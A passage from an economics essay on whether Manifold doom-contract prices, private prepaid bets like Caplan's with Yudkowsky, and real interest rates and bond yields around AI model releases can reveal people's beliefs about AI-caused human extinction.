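Each trader's belief stays the same from row to row. The price would fall to the median of 5% if each sceptic had about 4.4 times the λ of everyone else. It would rise to 14%, the price of Manifold's contract for 2100, if each alarmed trader had only 1.7 times everyone else's λ.

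A pollster who knows that one group is over-represented can reweight the answers. Reweighting is harder in a market because an observer sees only how many shares each person holds, which is λ multiplied by the disagreement. A holder of 100 YES shares could be a rich trader who is slightly worried or a poor one who is very worried. Rothschild and Sethi (2015), in *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure*, warn that prices lean towards the beliefs of the best-funded traders, who may not be the best informed. They add that past profits and losses reduce this effect by moving money to better forecasters. On Manifold, those profits come from other questions, so someone who won a lot of mana betting on sport has a large influence on the extinction price.

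### Paying to move the number

A signaller fits the same formula with one change. She buys S YES shares whatever they cost, so purchases balance when

Σλ(q − p) + S = 0, so p = Σλq / Σλ + S / Σλ

The price is now the average belief plus the effect of signallers' trades. In the example, the λs add up to 100, so a signaller who buys 500 YES shares raises the price by 5 points, from 10.4% to 15.4%. If half the sceptics and moderates stay away, the λs add up to 60, and the same purchase raises the price by 8.3 points. Someone who buys NO to mock the idea lowers the price in the same way.

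At low prices, mockery may cost more than alarm, even though NO pays if humanity survives. Suppose a contract for 2030 trades in dollars with YES at 5 cents. Someone who buys YES to signal alarm, and never expects to collect, gives up 5 cents a share. Someone who buys NO to mock the idea pays 95 cents. At a discount rate of 4%, even a certain dollar in 2030 is worth only 88 cents today, so he gives up 7 cents a share and ties up 19 times as much money.

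You can't tell from the trades alone whether somebody is voting or signalling. Rothschild and Sethi point out that a trader who enjoys owning a candidate's contract looks the same in the data as one with an extreme belief. A large YES purchase on a doom contract could likewise come from a confident pessimist or from a less worried trader who wants a frightening headline.

### Bias in contracts that do pay

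Two studies from October 2026 suggest that some people trade for reasons other than profit even on contracts that settle normally, where they could make a profit. Neither study proves that these traders were expressing themselves.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Crowds Believe in You*, examined 6,150 Manifold contracts in which 1,660 users asked about their own futures, such as whether they would finish a thesis draft by Friday. They rebuilt each price history from public order records and compared these contracts with 6,272 on outside events, written by other users. Final prices on the personal contracts averaged 49.4%, but only 45.0% of the contracts settled YES, so they were priced 4.4 points too high. Contracts on outside events were priced 0.9 points too high. When contracts of similar size, length and price were compared, the difference between the two kinds shrank from 3.5 points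 to 2.2.

Nearly all of the contracts opened at 50%, and the bias appeared once people began to trade. During the first day, human traders other than the creator lowered prices on outside events by an average of 4.5 points, towards the rate at which such events happen, but lowered prices on people's own goals by only 0.8 points. The correction came late, and much of it came from the people whose goals were being traded. Their orders accounted for 38% of the price movement towards the eventual outcome, compared with 9% for the creators of contracts on outside events.

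This could be because traders wanted the person to succeed, but Chen and colleagues say they can't tell hopeful trading from uninformed trading. A stranger who reads about the thesis knows little beyond the plan. Traders who had dealt with the person before did no better or worse than strangers at picking the winning side, which is weak evidence that friends weren't betting out of loyalty.

The study also doesn't imply that doom prices are too high. Most traders presumably don't welcome extinction, and the study's 294 contracts on unwelcome outcomes, such as a relapse or an illness, were overpriced by only 0.5 points, well within the margin of error. The late correction is more relevant, because a doom contract has nobody like the one trader in a personal contract who gradually learns the answer and can bet on it.

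Crane and Strumpf looked for expressive betting in political markets. Kalshi gave them anonymised records of $338 million in purchases of its election contracts, from 4 October 2024 to election day on 5 November. They sorted traders by how often they traded, reasoning that people who bet once are most like voters and those who bet thousands of times are most likely to be after profit.

| Trades made | Share of users | Share of volume | Money on Trump in the main contracts | Return per dollar traded |
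|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | 27% | −56% |
| 2–10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | 56% | −10% |
| 11–100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | 59% | −10% |
| 101–5,000 | 5.1% | 14.6% | 68% | −2% |
| Over 5,000 | 0.2% | 78.7% | 64% | +2% |

People who traded once put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris, who was behind in the market throughout and lost. To see whether this followed their politics, Crane and Strumpf compared traders from zip codes that had voted more than 75% Republican with those from zip codes that had voted less than 25% Republican. Among people who traded once, those from the Republican zip codes put 31 percentage points more of their money on Republican positions than those from the other group. Among people with more than 100 trades, the difference was −2.5 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. These frequent traders supplied 93% of the volume, so the partisan bets hardly affected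 the price.

Crane and Strumpf are cautious about reading the single bets as loyalty to Harris. Her contracts cost around 40 cents for most of the month, and casual bettors tend to overpay for outsiders in any sport. Crane and Strumpf estimate that even the Republicans among the one-time traders put most of their money on her, which a preference for long shots explains better than loyalty does.

Their 2016 data come from PredictIt, which kept profit-seekers from dominating by letting each trader invest at most $850 in a contract. Registered Republicans placed 58% of their shares on Trump and registered Democrats 36%, though only 239 traders in the data were registered with either party. In 2024, PredictIt's prices were also less accurate than those of exchanges without the cap. A doom contract can produce the same result without a cap if the people who trade for profit stay away.

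### The trader who held up Romney's price

The best-documented case of a single trader holding up a price is from Intrade's contracts on the 2012 US presidential election. Rothschild and Sethi had every transaction from 6,300 accounts, identified only by number. One account, which they call Trader B, supplied about a third of all the money bet on Mitt Romney in the last two weeks of the campaign.

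On the afternoon of election day, Intrade's order book contained bids for more than 40,000 Romney contracts at 28% to 30% of face value, far more than anyone was offering to sell. It also contained offers to sell more than 35,000 Barack Obama contracts at 70% to 71%. These orders kept Romney's price from falling and Obama's from rising. On Betfair, a rival exchange, prices moved towards Obama as news came in, but Intrade's barely moved. Trader B spent more than $375,000 in 90 minutes that evening to hold Intrade's prices in place. When he withdrew at around 9 p.m., Obama's price there jumped to Betfair's level. Trader B lost about $6.9 million over the campaign.

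Rothschild and Sethi consider three motives for Trader B. He may have thought Romney was underpriced, but he could have bought the same bet for less on Betfair, although Americans found that exchange harder to use. He may have been insuring other investments, but the stock market didn't move with Romney's chances in the way this would have required. Or he may have wanted to make the race look closer to keep up donations, morale and turnout. They find this last motive the most plausible but can't prove it.

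### Why the usual correction is weak here

Economists have a good reply to worries about signallers: their losses pay other people to correct the price. Wei (2012), in *Trying to game Intrade*, describes a trader who spent about $17,800 after the last presidential debate and pushed Romney's price from 40% to 48%. Six minutes later it was back at 41%. Wei quotes the economist Alex Tabarrok, who commented on a similar attempt four years earlier. Tabarrok cited a finding by Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea that manipulation can improve these markets because it offers informed investors "a free lunch".

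If 40% was the right price for Romney in 2012, a trader who bet against him at 48% paid 52 cents for a contract worth 60, an expected gain of 15% in two weeks. The long wait makes a similar bet on a doom contract less attractive. If someone buys YES on a one-dollar contract for 2030 as a public signal, a sceptic who wants 4% a year has no reason to bet against them until they push the price above 12 cents.

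Traders have even less reason to correct the price when someone pushes it down to mock the idea of extinction. In an election market, they could buy the underpriced side and collect if it won. In an extinction market, the underpriced side is YES, which cannot pay out, so a buyer can profit only by reselling it.

Trader B's success also shows that profit-seekers need money already on an exchange to correct its price. Rothschild and Sethi write that moving the price past his orders would have taken more than $100,000 at one point that evening, and nobody could transfer funds to Intrade quickly enough. But anyone could see that Intrade's price was out of line with Betfair's, and the polls closed within hours. Doom contracts have no large real-money exchange to compare prices with, and no result will expose a bad price.

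Other traders may even help the signaller by taking her price as evidence. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) simulates a large biased trader among people who partly follow the market price. Traders seem especially likely to follow the price on a question where few people have much other evidence.

### Telling the three readings apart

A single price is compatible with all three readings, but they differ on how it should respond when conditions change.

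| Change | If prices are too low | If prices are noise | If prices are polls or signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sponsor adds liquidity | YES falls, because traders who count only survival can buy more NO before the price moves | Jumps get smaller, with no particular direction | A poll stays near the stake-weighted average belief; a signal fades unless the signaller spends more |
| The exchange lends back part of each stake | YES falls, because NO buyers have the larger deposits | More trade and fewer contradictions between contracts, with no particular direction | A poll moves towards whoever borrows and bets more; a signal gets stronger if signallers were short of mana |
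| The deadline nears | YES falls faster than beliefs do, as the wait gets cheaper for NO buyers | The price sits still between visitors, then jumps | A poll falls in step with the remaining risk; a signal follows publicity |
| Expert surveys shift | Little response, because belief doesn't affect the choice of a trader who counts only survival and would otherwise save the stake | No consistent response | A poll follows the surveys; a signal follows the news coverage |

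The evidence on liquidity is indirect, since no test has turned up in which somebody added liquidity to a doom contract and tracked the price. Rasooly and Rozzi found that traders on ordinary Manifold contracts partly reversed random pushes to the price, which suggests that those prices reflected some opinion and weren't pure noise. Crane and Strumpf found that Kalshi was more accurate than the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight on 19 Senate races, where trades totaled $10 million, but less accurate on 24 House districts, where they totaled $236,000. The House contracts ran for six days, and they say the sample is too small to rule out an unlucky week.

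The effect of loans should be easier to study, because Manifold has changed their terms more than once. If doom prices are too low because traders lean towards NO, the price of YES should have fallen each time loans became more generous, while the prices of contracts due to settle within days should have hardly moved. Nobody appears to have published that comparison.

The small contract on rogue AI that went eight months without a bet behaved as it would if its price were noise. The main contract for 2030 allows a sharper test as its deadline approaches. If traders are reporting their beliefs and the yearly risk stays the same, the price should fall steadily from 5% in June 2026 to about 1.8% by September 2028. If they treat mana like dollars earning 4%, sceptics have no reason to push the price below 5% until about that date, when the remaining wait becomes short enough to make NO worth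 buying at 95 cents. A steady decline would suggest that the price works like an opinion poll, while a price that stays near 5% for two years and then drops would suggest that the wait for payment was keeping it up.

There is almost no evidence on whether the market price follows surveys of expert opinion. An earlier forum post quoted a Manifold price of 13% for extinction by 2100, and the price in June 2026 was 14%, but two readings can't show whether it followed expert opinion in between.

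Manifold's public order records could help separate voters from signallers. Chen and colleagues used them to work out who had moved each price and when, and the same method would work on doom contracts. A voter who puts the risk at 20% should stop buying YES when the price reaches 20 cents and switch to NO above that. A signaller keeps buying, and someone who bought for resale sells as the price rises. A voter who puts the risk at 90% would also keep buying, so researchers would need to survey traders privately as well. A trader who gives 10% in the survey but still buys YES at 20 cents is either signalling or planning to resell.

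## Bets and loans in which the sceptic pays first

The holder of a YES share pays now and can collect only after everyone is dead. Two people who bet privately can avoid this by reversing the order of payment. In a prepaid bet, the sceptic gives the pessimist money today, and the pessimist repays a larger sum on an agreed date if humanity is still alive. The sceptic then makes a profit, while if extinction comes first, the pessimist has had extra money to spend beforehand.

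Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 on these terms in January 2017. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI ends the world before 2030.

| | January 2017 | Humanity survives to 2030 | AI causes extinction first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | receives $100 | pays $200 | pays nothing |
| Caplan | pays $100 | receives $200 | receives nothing |

Caplan's side has the same payoffs as 200 NO shares bought at 50 cents each. On an exchange with full collateral, someone would also have had to pay $100 for the 200 matching YES shares, and the exchange would have held the $200 until 2030. In the private bet, Yudkowsky deposited nothing and could spend Caplan's $100 immediately.

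Having the sceptic pay first also makes it easier for two people to agree on a price. With full collateral and a 4% discount rate, no price suits both traders in a contract for 2030 unless they disagree by more than 13 percentage points. In a prepaid bet over the same 3.1 years, a sceptic who is certain of survival wants at least $1.13 back for each dollar he pays. A pessimist who puts the chance of extinction at 20% expects to repay only 80% of the time, so she can promise up to 1.13 / 0.8, or about $1.42. If she puts it at 5%, she can still promise $1.19. Any disagreement leaves room for a deal if the sceptic trusts her to pay.

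### The terms of three bets

The 2017 bet has unusually careful terms for a $100 stake. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth". He also wins if someone deliberately ends the world using an AI they control, though he could not realistically collect. If Yudkowsky dies, the debt passes to his main heir, as long as the inheritance is worth more than $200.

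The next bet, made in 2024, was 100 times larger. Vasco Grilo paid €10,000 to PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. In return, Greg Colbourn, who supports PauseAI, agreed to pay Grilo or an organisation of his choice €20,000, adjusted for US inflation, if Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027. Grilo put the risk of extinction at about one in ten million a year, while Colbourn thought human-level AI was at most five years away and about 90% likely to end in doom. Grilo wanted to win more money for animal welfare, which he had come to think a better cause than AI safety.

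Caplan (2026) announced a second bet, this time with Colbourn, in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*. Caplan paid Colbourn $250 and will get $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by the start of 2030.

In all three bets the pessimist repays twice what she received, so the implied interest rate depends only on how long she has the money. If she receives S and repays R after T years, the yearly rate is

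(R / S)^(1/T) − 1

The 2017 bet runs for just under 13 years, so doubling the money requires a return of 5.5% a year. Caplan gives the same figure and sees the bet mainly as a wager that real interest rates (rates after inflation) will stay below it. The Grilo bet runs for 3.67 years, which requires 20.8% a year. Doubling over exactly four years would require 18.9%, and Caplan's second bet lasts a little less than that, so its rate is close to 20%.

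### When the pessimist breaks even

Suppose the pessimist can't borrow anywhere else and discounts future money at a rate r. She receives S now and expects to repay R with probability 1 − q, where q is her estimate of the chance of extinction before the repayment date. She breaks even when

S = (1 − q) × R × exp(−rT), so q = 1 − (S / R) × exp(rT)

If she values a dollar later as much as a dollar now, r is zero and each bet breaks even at 50%. A higher discount rate makes the bet attractive at lower estimates of the risk, because she cares less about the repayment:

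| Bet | Implied real rate | Break-even at 0% | At 4% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 to 2030 | 5.5% | 50% | 16% | any belief |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 to end of 2027 | 20.8% | 50% | 42% | 28% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 to 2030 | about 20% | 50% | 42% | 27% |

The "any belief" entry means a person who discounts at 10% should take a 5.5% loan even if she is sure AI is harmless.

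Colbourn put the chance of extinction before his first repayment date at slightly under 50%. At 50% and a 4% discount rate, he receives €10,000 now for a repayment with an expected cost of about €8,600 in today's money. Caplan says pessimists should find his second bet more attractive than his first, because AI has advanced faster since 2017 than most people expected. But the second bet's implied interest rate is nearly four times the first's. At a 4% discount rate, a pessimist had to put the chance of extinction at 16% to break even on the first bet, and has to put it at 42% to break even on the second.

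A person who takes a prepaid bet may not think extinction is as likely as these thresholds imply, which for the second bet is at least 42% before 2030. In the comments below Caplan's announcement of the first bet, Yudkowsky explained that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, while Caplan had won all of his. He had therefore asked for a bet that Caplan would win if the world survived, to exploit "Bryan's amazing bet-winning ability". He added that the bet didn't necessarily represent a strong view about the risk.

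### An ordinary loan ends the same way

A more serious problem is that the thresholds assume she can't borrow elsewhere. A mortgage would also go unrepaid if the world ended, and the economist Scott Sumner asked under the same announcement how the bet differed from any other loan.

In a prepaid bet, she repays B for each dollar received, while in an ordinary loan of the same length she repays L. If she thinks the probability of extinction before repayment is q, her expected repayments are (1 − q) × B and (1 − q) × L. If L is smaller, the loan is better for every q below 1, and at q = 1 she expects to repay neither. Her belief about extinction may therefore affect whether she should borrow, but not whether she should borrow from a sceptic or a bank.

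Colbourn could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10% a year. At that rate, he would owe about €14,200 on a €10,000 loan after 3.67 years, compared with €20,000 plus inflation if he lost the bet. Even at 15%, he would owe only €16,700. One critic said that the market for four-year personal loans was already a market for this kind of bet.

Colbourn replied that banks had refused him a mortgage because his income was small and irregular, despite his assets, and that the lender on a crypto loan can demand more collateral or sell what it holds if prices fall. But he said the bet appealed to him mainly as a signal that he took the danger seriously, and as a challenge to people who dismissed it to risk money too. He also thought that money given to PauseAI in 2024 would do far more good than twice as much given in 2028.

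Grilo replied that cheaper loans are a reason to borrow more, not to refuse the bet. A pessimist should borrow from the cheapest source until borrowing another euro would cost as much as the bet does, and then use both. That seems right, but it means that an observer who sees her take the bet learns that her next loan elsewhere would have cost at least 20% a year, or that she wanted the publicity. A homeowner with a good salary and the same fear of AI could borrow for less, so she would turn the bet down.

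The objection works because a prepaid bet and a loan both require repayment if the world survives, so it wouldn't apply to a bet with a narrower condition. A commenter under Caplan's announcement claimed to have paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 for a promise of $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if somebody creates unaligned superintelligent AI and the world is not destroyed. No bank offers a loan that the borrower repays only in that case. Accepting the bet would be evidence that Yudkowsky thought survival after such an event very unlikely, but weak evidence, because only $10 changed hands.

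### Default and collateral

A sceptic may also lose because the pessimist doesn't pay. A sceptic who is sure that humanity will survive, and who discounts at a rate r, breaks even when the chance of repayment is exp(rT) / (R / S). Grilo expected shares to return 5% a year after inflation, which would have turned each euro into 1.20 by the end of the bet. The bet promised 2 euros for each one, so he needed a 60% chance of full repayment. He expected to realise about 90% of the potential benefit. At a 4% discount rate, Caplan needed an 84% chance in his first bet but only 58% in his second. Part of the 20% rate may therefore compensate for the risk of default, as part of the interest on any unsecured loan does.

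The believer's view of AI also affects the risk of default. A commenter on the 2017 bet pointed out that this applied to Yudkowsky, since someone who expects the world to end has less reason to keep money for later. A critic of the Grilo bet argued that a person who really expects doom within four years should spend everything and worry about her reputation if she turns out to be wrong. On this view, the more someone wants to bet, the less the sceptic should trust them. Colbourn answered that he valued his reputation more than the sums involved, and that such short-term selfishness was part of what had made AI dangerous. Grilo was somewhat reassured that Colbourn wanted the money for a cause. None of the three bets has reached its repayment date, so there is no record yet of whether believers repay.

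Collateral would protect the sceptic, but it can take away what the pessimist gained from being paid first. Suppose Colbourn had put €20,000 into escrow, an account held by a third party, in exchange for Grilo's €10,000. Until the end of 2027, he would have had €10,000 less to spend than if he had never bet. People who discussed the bet attributed this objection to Yudkowsky. One of them told Colbourn that he would do better to donate his own money now than to lock up twice as much to get the same amount from somebody else. Loans on a cryptocurrency exchange that require the borrower to deposit more than she takes out have the same problem, unless she would have held the deposited assets anyway.

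A house makes better collateral because its owner can go on living in it. If she is right about extinction, she will have had the use of both the house and the cash until then. One sceptic offered to bet up to $10,000 with a house as security. Colbourn owned a house that he rented out and had offered to bet as much as $250,000, but he had heard that a court probably wouldn't enforce such a contract. Sumner's objection applies here too, because banks can already lend against a house with far less legal uncertainty.

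### Would sincere pessimists borrow heavily?

Caplan takes the same facts as evidence that pessimists don't believe what they say. He has never met one who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years, and he thinks anyone who took the view seriously "obviously would so borrow".

How much a pessimist should borrow depends on how pessimistic she is, because she has to live with the debt if she is wrong. Suppose she has $100,000 to spend before 2030 and another $100,000 to spend over an equally long period afterwards, if she survives. As in the earlier model of cautious betting, the value she gets from money rises with its logarithm, so each extra dollar matters less as she gets richer. She borrows x thousand dollars now and repays mx later. The best x balances the value of the last dollar in the two periods:

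1 / (100 + x) = (1 − q) × m / (100 − mx)

Solving for x gives

x = 100 × (1 − (1 − q)m) / (m × (2 − q))

If the answer is negative, she shouldn't borrow at all.

| Her estimate of extinction before repayment | Interest-free loan | Repays 1.25 times the loan | Repays double, as in the bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $11,100 | $0 | $0 |
| 50% | $33,300 | $20,000 | $0 |
| 90% | $81,800 | $63,600 | $36,400 |

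Caplan's point holds for someone who is 90% sure that the world will end by 2030. She should borrow a large part of her future income, even on his terms. But most worried people aren't that sure. Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who spoke out in September, put the risk at more than 10% within a decade. Even at 20% over ten years, the chance of never having to repay is worth only about 2 percentage points of interest a year, less than the gap between what many people pay on an unsecured loan and what they earn on savings. The model leaves out impatience, which would make everyone borrow more, and lenders' limits on how much people can borrow.

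A pessimist may have other reasons not to borrow heavily. If she hopes to reduce the danger, she may need savings and a good reputation to do it. She may also plan for humanity's survival, because no plan can help her otherwise, and if humanity survives she will have to repay her debts. Or she may enjoy her work and family and have no use for a more lavish final decade.

These replies explain why sincere pessimists might not borrow, but they also make borrowing a worse test of belief, because someone who thinks AI has a 20% chance of causing human extinction may have the same mortgage as someone with no fear of AI.

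### From private loans to interest rates

If many people want to spend more and save less, interest rates should rise for everyone. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish use this to argue that long-term interest rates reveal what investors expect from AI. Their argument applies to the whole economy the same choice between saving and spending that changes what a NO share is worth to a single pessimist.

The formula they use, the Ramsey rule, comes from comparing a dollar spent today with a dollar saved for a year. Let a person's consumption be c₀ this year and c₁ next year. In a year when she consumes c, one more dollar is worth c^(−σ) to her, where σ measures how quickly that value falls as her consumption rises. If σ is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much.

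If she saves the dollar at a real interest rate r, she has exp(r) dollars next year. Impatience reduces their value by a factor of exp(−δ). If h is the yearly risk of extinction, the chance that she is alive to spend them reduces it by a further factor of exp(−h). She is willing to save a little, but no more, when the two uses of the dollar are equally good:

c₀^(−σ) = exp(r − δ − h) × c₁^(−σ)

With consumption growing at a rate g, c₁ is c₀ × exp(g). Putting that in and taking logarithms gives 0 = r − δ − h − σg, or

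r = δ + h + σg

Economists usually combine the first two terms into a single discount rate, ρ = δ + h, and write r = ρ + σg. The extinction risk is part of ρ, so each percentage point of yearly risk raises the interest rate by one point. Growth raises it too, because people who expect to be much richer next year also have little reason to save today.

The example in the original post by Chow and colleagues sets ρ at 1% and σ at 1. Growth of 2% a year then gives an interest rate of 3%. If AI raised growth to 30%, the rate would be 31%. A 50% chance of extinction within ten years is equivalent to a risk of 6.9% a year, which would add 6.9 points to ten-year rates. Real rates in the post's data never went above 5%.

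The evidence is better for the growth half of the formula than for the risk half. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) used surveys of forecasters in 89 countries over 30 years to separate real interest rates from expected inflation, and found that real rates are higher when expected growth is higher. In the abstract of the December 2024 version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, they call the relationship causal.

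Chow and colleagues found almost no direct evidence on extinction and relied on studies of individuals. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. A few studies found that people who feared nuclear war during the Cold War saved less. So people who expect to die sooner seem to save less, but none of these studies shows how much a shared risk of extinction changes the interest rate.

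A disaster that leaves survivors can instead lower interest rates, because people who expect to be alive but poor have a strong reason to save. An investor who fears that AI will kill a tenth of humanity and wreck the economy may therefore buy more government bonds, while one who fears that it will kill everyone buys fewer.

### What current rates rule out

The 30-year real rate in the US ended 2022 at 1.6%, just before the original post appeared in January 2023. Chow and colleagues concluded that either markets didn't expect transformative AI for decades or they were badly wrong, in which case people who knew better could borrow cheaply and profit when rates rose. Jakob, working backwards from the last day, challenges the claim that these people could profit, since the gains might arrive only when money no longer mattered.

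On 31 March 2026, in the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%. He called this the highest in 20 to 25 years but within historical norms, and far below what it would be if markets shared the expectations about AI common in San Francisco. He attributed most of the rise since the pandemic to monetary policy and the fight against inflation, and said AI companies' heavy borrowing to build data centres had probably added to it. Such borrowing is a third way for AI to raise rates, unrelated to extinction risk.

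Halperin now claims only that real rates can rule out markets confidently expecting growth of 10% or 30% a year in the near future. He thinks even an increase to 5% would be hard to detect. The June 2026 version of the paper keeps the central result that growth and existential risk both raise real rates, but it also allows that greater uncertainty about the future could lower them by making people save as a precaution.

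### Bond yields around new AI models

Nobody knows what the normal level of interest rates should be, so it is easier to study how rates change. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) tracked the yields on US government bonds around the release of new AI models. A bond's yield is the yearly return a buyer gets at its current price. The July 2026 version of the paper covers 30 release dates from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025.

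If investors think AI will bring either rapid growth or extinction, bond yields should rise when a new model turns out better than expected. Instead they fell, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds. The drop began 10 to 15 trading days before the release and lasted for at least 30 trading days afterwards. An early start is plausible, since outside testers often see a model before the public does.

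Andrews and Farboodi checked whether chance could explain the fall by drawing random sets of dates from the same years and repeating the calculation 5,000 times. After allowing for the many bonds they tested, a pattern as strong as the real one would turn up by chance about 4% of the time with a window of 15 trading days on each side of the release, and 13% of the time with 30 days. A second test, which makes weaker assumptions about when companies release models, gave 8% and 15%. The evidence for the initial fall is therefore fairly good, but it is weaker for the fall lasting six weeks.

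They then sorted the releases by how Metaculus forecasts of when general AI will arrive changed around each one. The forecast date moved closer for 17 releases and further away for 13. Yields fell mainly around the 17 that looked like faster progress, and did not change by a statistically significant amount around the other 13. Dropping any one release hardly changed this pattern, though dropping some combinations of two or three could make it statistically insignificant.

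In the simplest model, which resembles the Ramsey rule with σ set at 2, the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, meaning extinction or a world so rich that money no longer matters, by 0.098 points. The second figure is twice the first because σ multiplies growth but not the chance of an extreme outcome. Over 30 releases, the falls add up to 1.47 points for growth or 2.93 points for that yearly chance.

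Investors are unlikely to have updated by that much. They would have had to start with at least a 2.93% yearly probability of doom or paradise, then lower it with each better model. The 30-year real rate rose by more than a percentage point over roughly the same period, so something outside the release windows must have raised yields by more than the releases lowered them.

Andrews and Farboodi also test whether extinction fears alone could be responsible, by comparing ordinary government bonds with inflation-protected ones that mature on the same date. Extinction would make both worthless, so a change in its probability should move both prices by the same percentage and leave their ratio unchanged. But around the releases, the ratio rose for bonds with nine or more years to maturity, so something that matters if humanity survives, such as expected inflation, must also have changed.

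### Other reasons for yields to fall

Several economists have explained how good news about AI could lower yields without making anyone expect slower growth. One explanation is in a second paper by Maresca, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). Some people own shares in companies that gain from AI, while others depend on wages that AI may reduce. If the wage earners hold the bonds, they expect to be poorer and want to save more, which lowers yields. In Maresca's model, safe interest rates fall to near zero even as growth rises from 2% to 11%.

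The economist Ricardo Caballero reaches a similar result. In his account, AI makes the rich wealthier, they save a larger share of that wealth than other people would, and their savings push interest rates down.

A third explanation for falling yields is that faster growth would make lending to the government safer. Hanno Lustig and his co-authors Kung and Paron point out in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth raises tax revenue much more than spending. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would make US government debt worth $1.3 trillion more. Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in the price of insurance against a US government default, which should have dropped if this were the main cause.

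Growth may also mean new goods rather than more of the same ones. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI leads to products that nobody can buy yet, people might save to afford them. Andrews and Farboodi mention that AI raises growth but not interest rates in some models, including models with a growing variety of goods.

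The choice of models matters at least as much as the choice of theory. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren 2026) added releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and so covered 23 open and 24 closed releases. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around the closed releases and rose by about 0.1 points around the open ones, and the effect across all 47 was close to zero. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus forecast closer and those that moved it further away. Open and closed models use similar technology, so changed beliefs about its danger don't easily explain why yields moved in opposite directions.

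*Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) uses a different measure, the real short-term rate that investors expect five to ten years ahead, once temporary shocks have passed. Many estimates of this rate have risen by about a percentage point since 2020. In three-day windows around AI news, however, the paper's four estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points. This suggests that AI news didn't cause the rise in rates, but it isn't independent confirmation, because the paper takes its approach to AI dates from the two earlier studies.

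### Can interest rates show that doom prices are too low?

In some respects, the loan market is a better place than Manifold to look for beliefs about extinction. A pessimist can act on her view by saving less or borrowing more, and she enjoys the money while she is alive. The market for US government debt is also too large for a small subsidy or a few determined traders to control the price.

The difficulty is the size of the effect. If we take Manifold's two main extinction prices literally, the risk is 5% by 2030 and 14% by 2100. The yearly risk then averages about 0.6% over the ten years from June 2026 and 0.3% over 30 years, so investors with those beliefs would add 0.6 percentage points to ten-year interest rates and 0.3 points to 30-year rates. If the payment problem has pushed the prices far below what people believe, and the real beliefs are 15% and 40%, investors would add about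 1.9 points to ten-year rates and 1.0 point to 30-year rates.

The 30-year rate differs by 0.7 points between these two cases. An extra 0.7 points of expected growth would have the same effect if σ is 1, and so would a small change in impatience. Halperin estimates that long-term rates have risen by about 3.5 points since the depths of the pandemic, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI.

The current level of the 30-year rate doesn't settle the matter either. With growth of 2%, σ at 1 and no impatience, a rate of 2.75% leaves at most 0.75% a year for extinction risk, which adds up to 20% over 30 years. The Manifold prices imply 8.5% over that period, so the true belief could be more than twice as high. But impatience of 0.75% a year would explain the rest of the rate without any extinction risk. If σ is 2, as Andrews and Farboodi assume, the formula predicts a rate of 4% even with no extinction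 risk, which is already too high. We can't estimate a risk of a few tenths of a percent a year from a formula that misses the rate by more than a point under a standard assumption.

Even if interest rates could be read perfectly, they would reflect the beliefs of investors, weighted by wealth, rather than those of Manifold's traders. Those investors may never have thought about extinction. If they put the risk at zero while the traders privately put it at 40%, a price of 14% would understate the traders' estimate and overstate the investors'.

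Low rates do seem to rule out the possibility that the people who own most of the world's wealth think extinction is probable within ten years and are spending accordingly, but Manifold's prices never suggested this.

Comparing changes in yields and doom prices could be more informative than looking at either alone. If yields fell around the 17 faster releases because investors thought extinction less likely, doom prices might have fallen in the same weeks. If doom prices rose while yields fell, explanations based on wages, savings or government debt would be more plausible. Manifold's trading records are public, so this comparison could be made with any doom contract that was active at the time and traded enough that its price changes were not just noise.

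## Contracts that settle while people are still alive

Interest rates are too imprecise to reveal a small yearly risk of extinction, and prepaid bets depend heavily on who can borrow cheaply. Another approach keeps the exchange or forecasting contest but replaces extinction with something people can observe in time to collect their winnings. The proposals range from contracts on smaller disasters to prizes for predicting what other forecasters will say.

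### Smaller disasters

In April 2025, Manifold had eight contracts on the death toll of an AI disaster before 2040. Their prices ranged from 78% for at least 100 deaths to 25% for at least a million and 7% for at least a billion. The idea is to extend this curve to estimate the probability that such a disaster kills everyone.

Wars and plagues suggest a way to do it. Their death tolls roughly follow a power law, which means that multiplying the toll by a given factor always divides the probability by the same amount:

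P(at least N deaths) = C × N^(−a)

As N rises from a million deaths to a billion, the price falls from 25% to 7%, so a is log(25/7) / log(1,000), or 0.184. Going from a billion to 8 billion divides the price by 8^0.184, or 1.47, which gives 4.8% for extinction by 2040.

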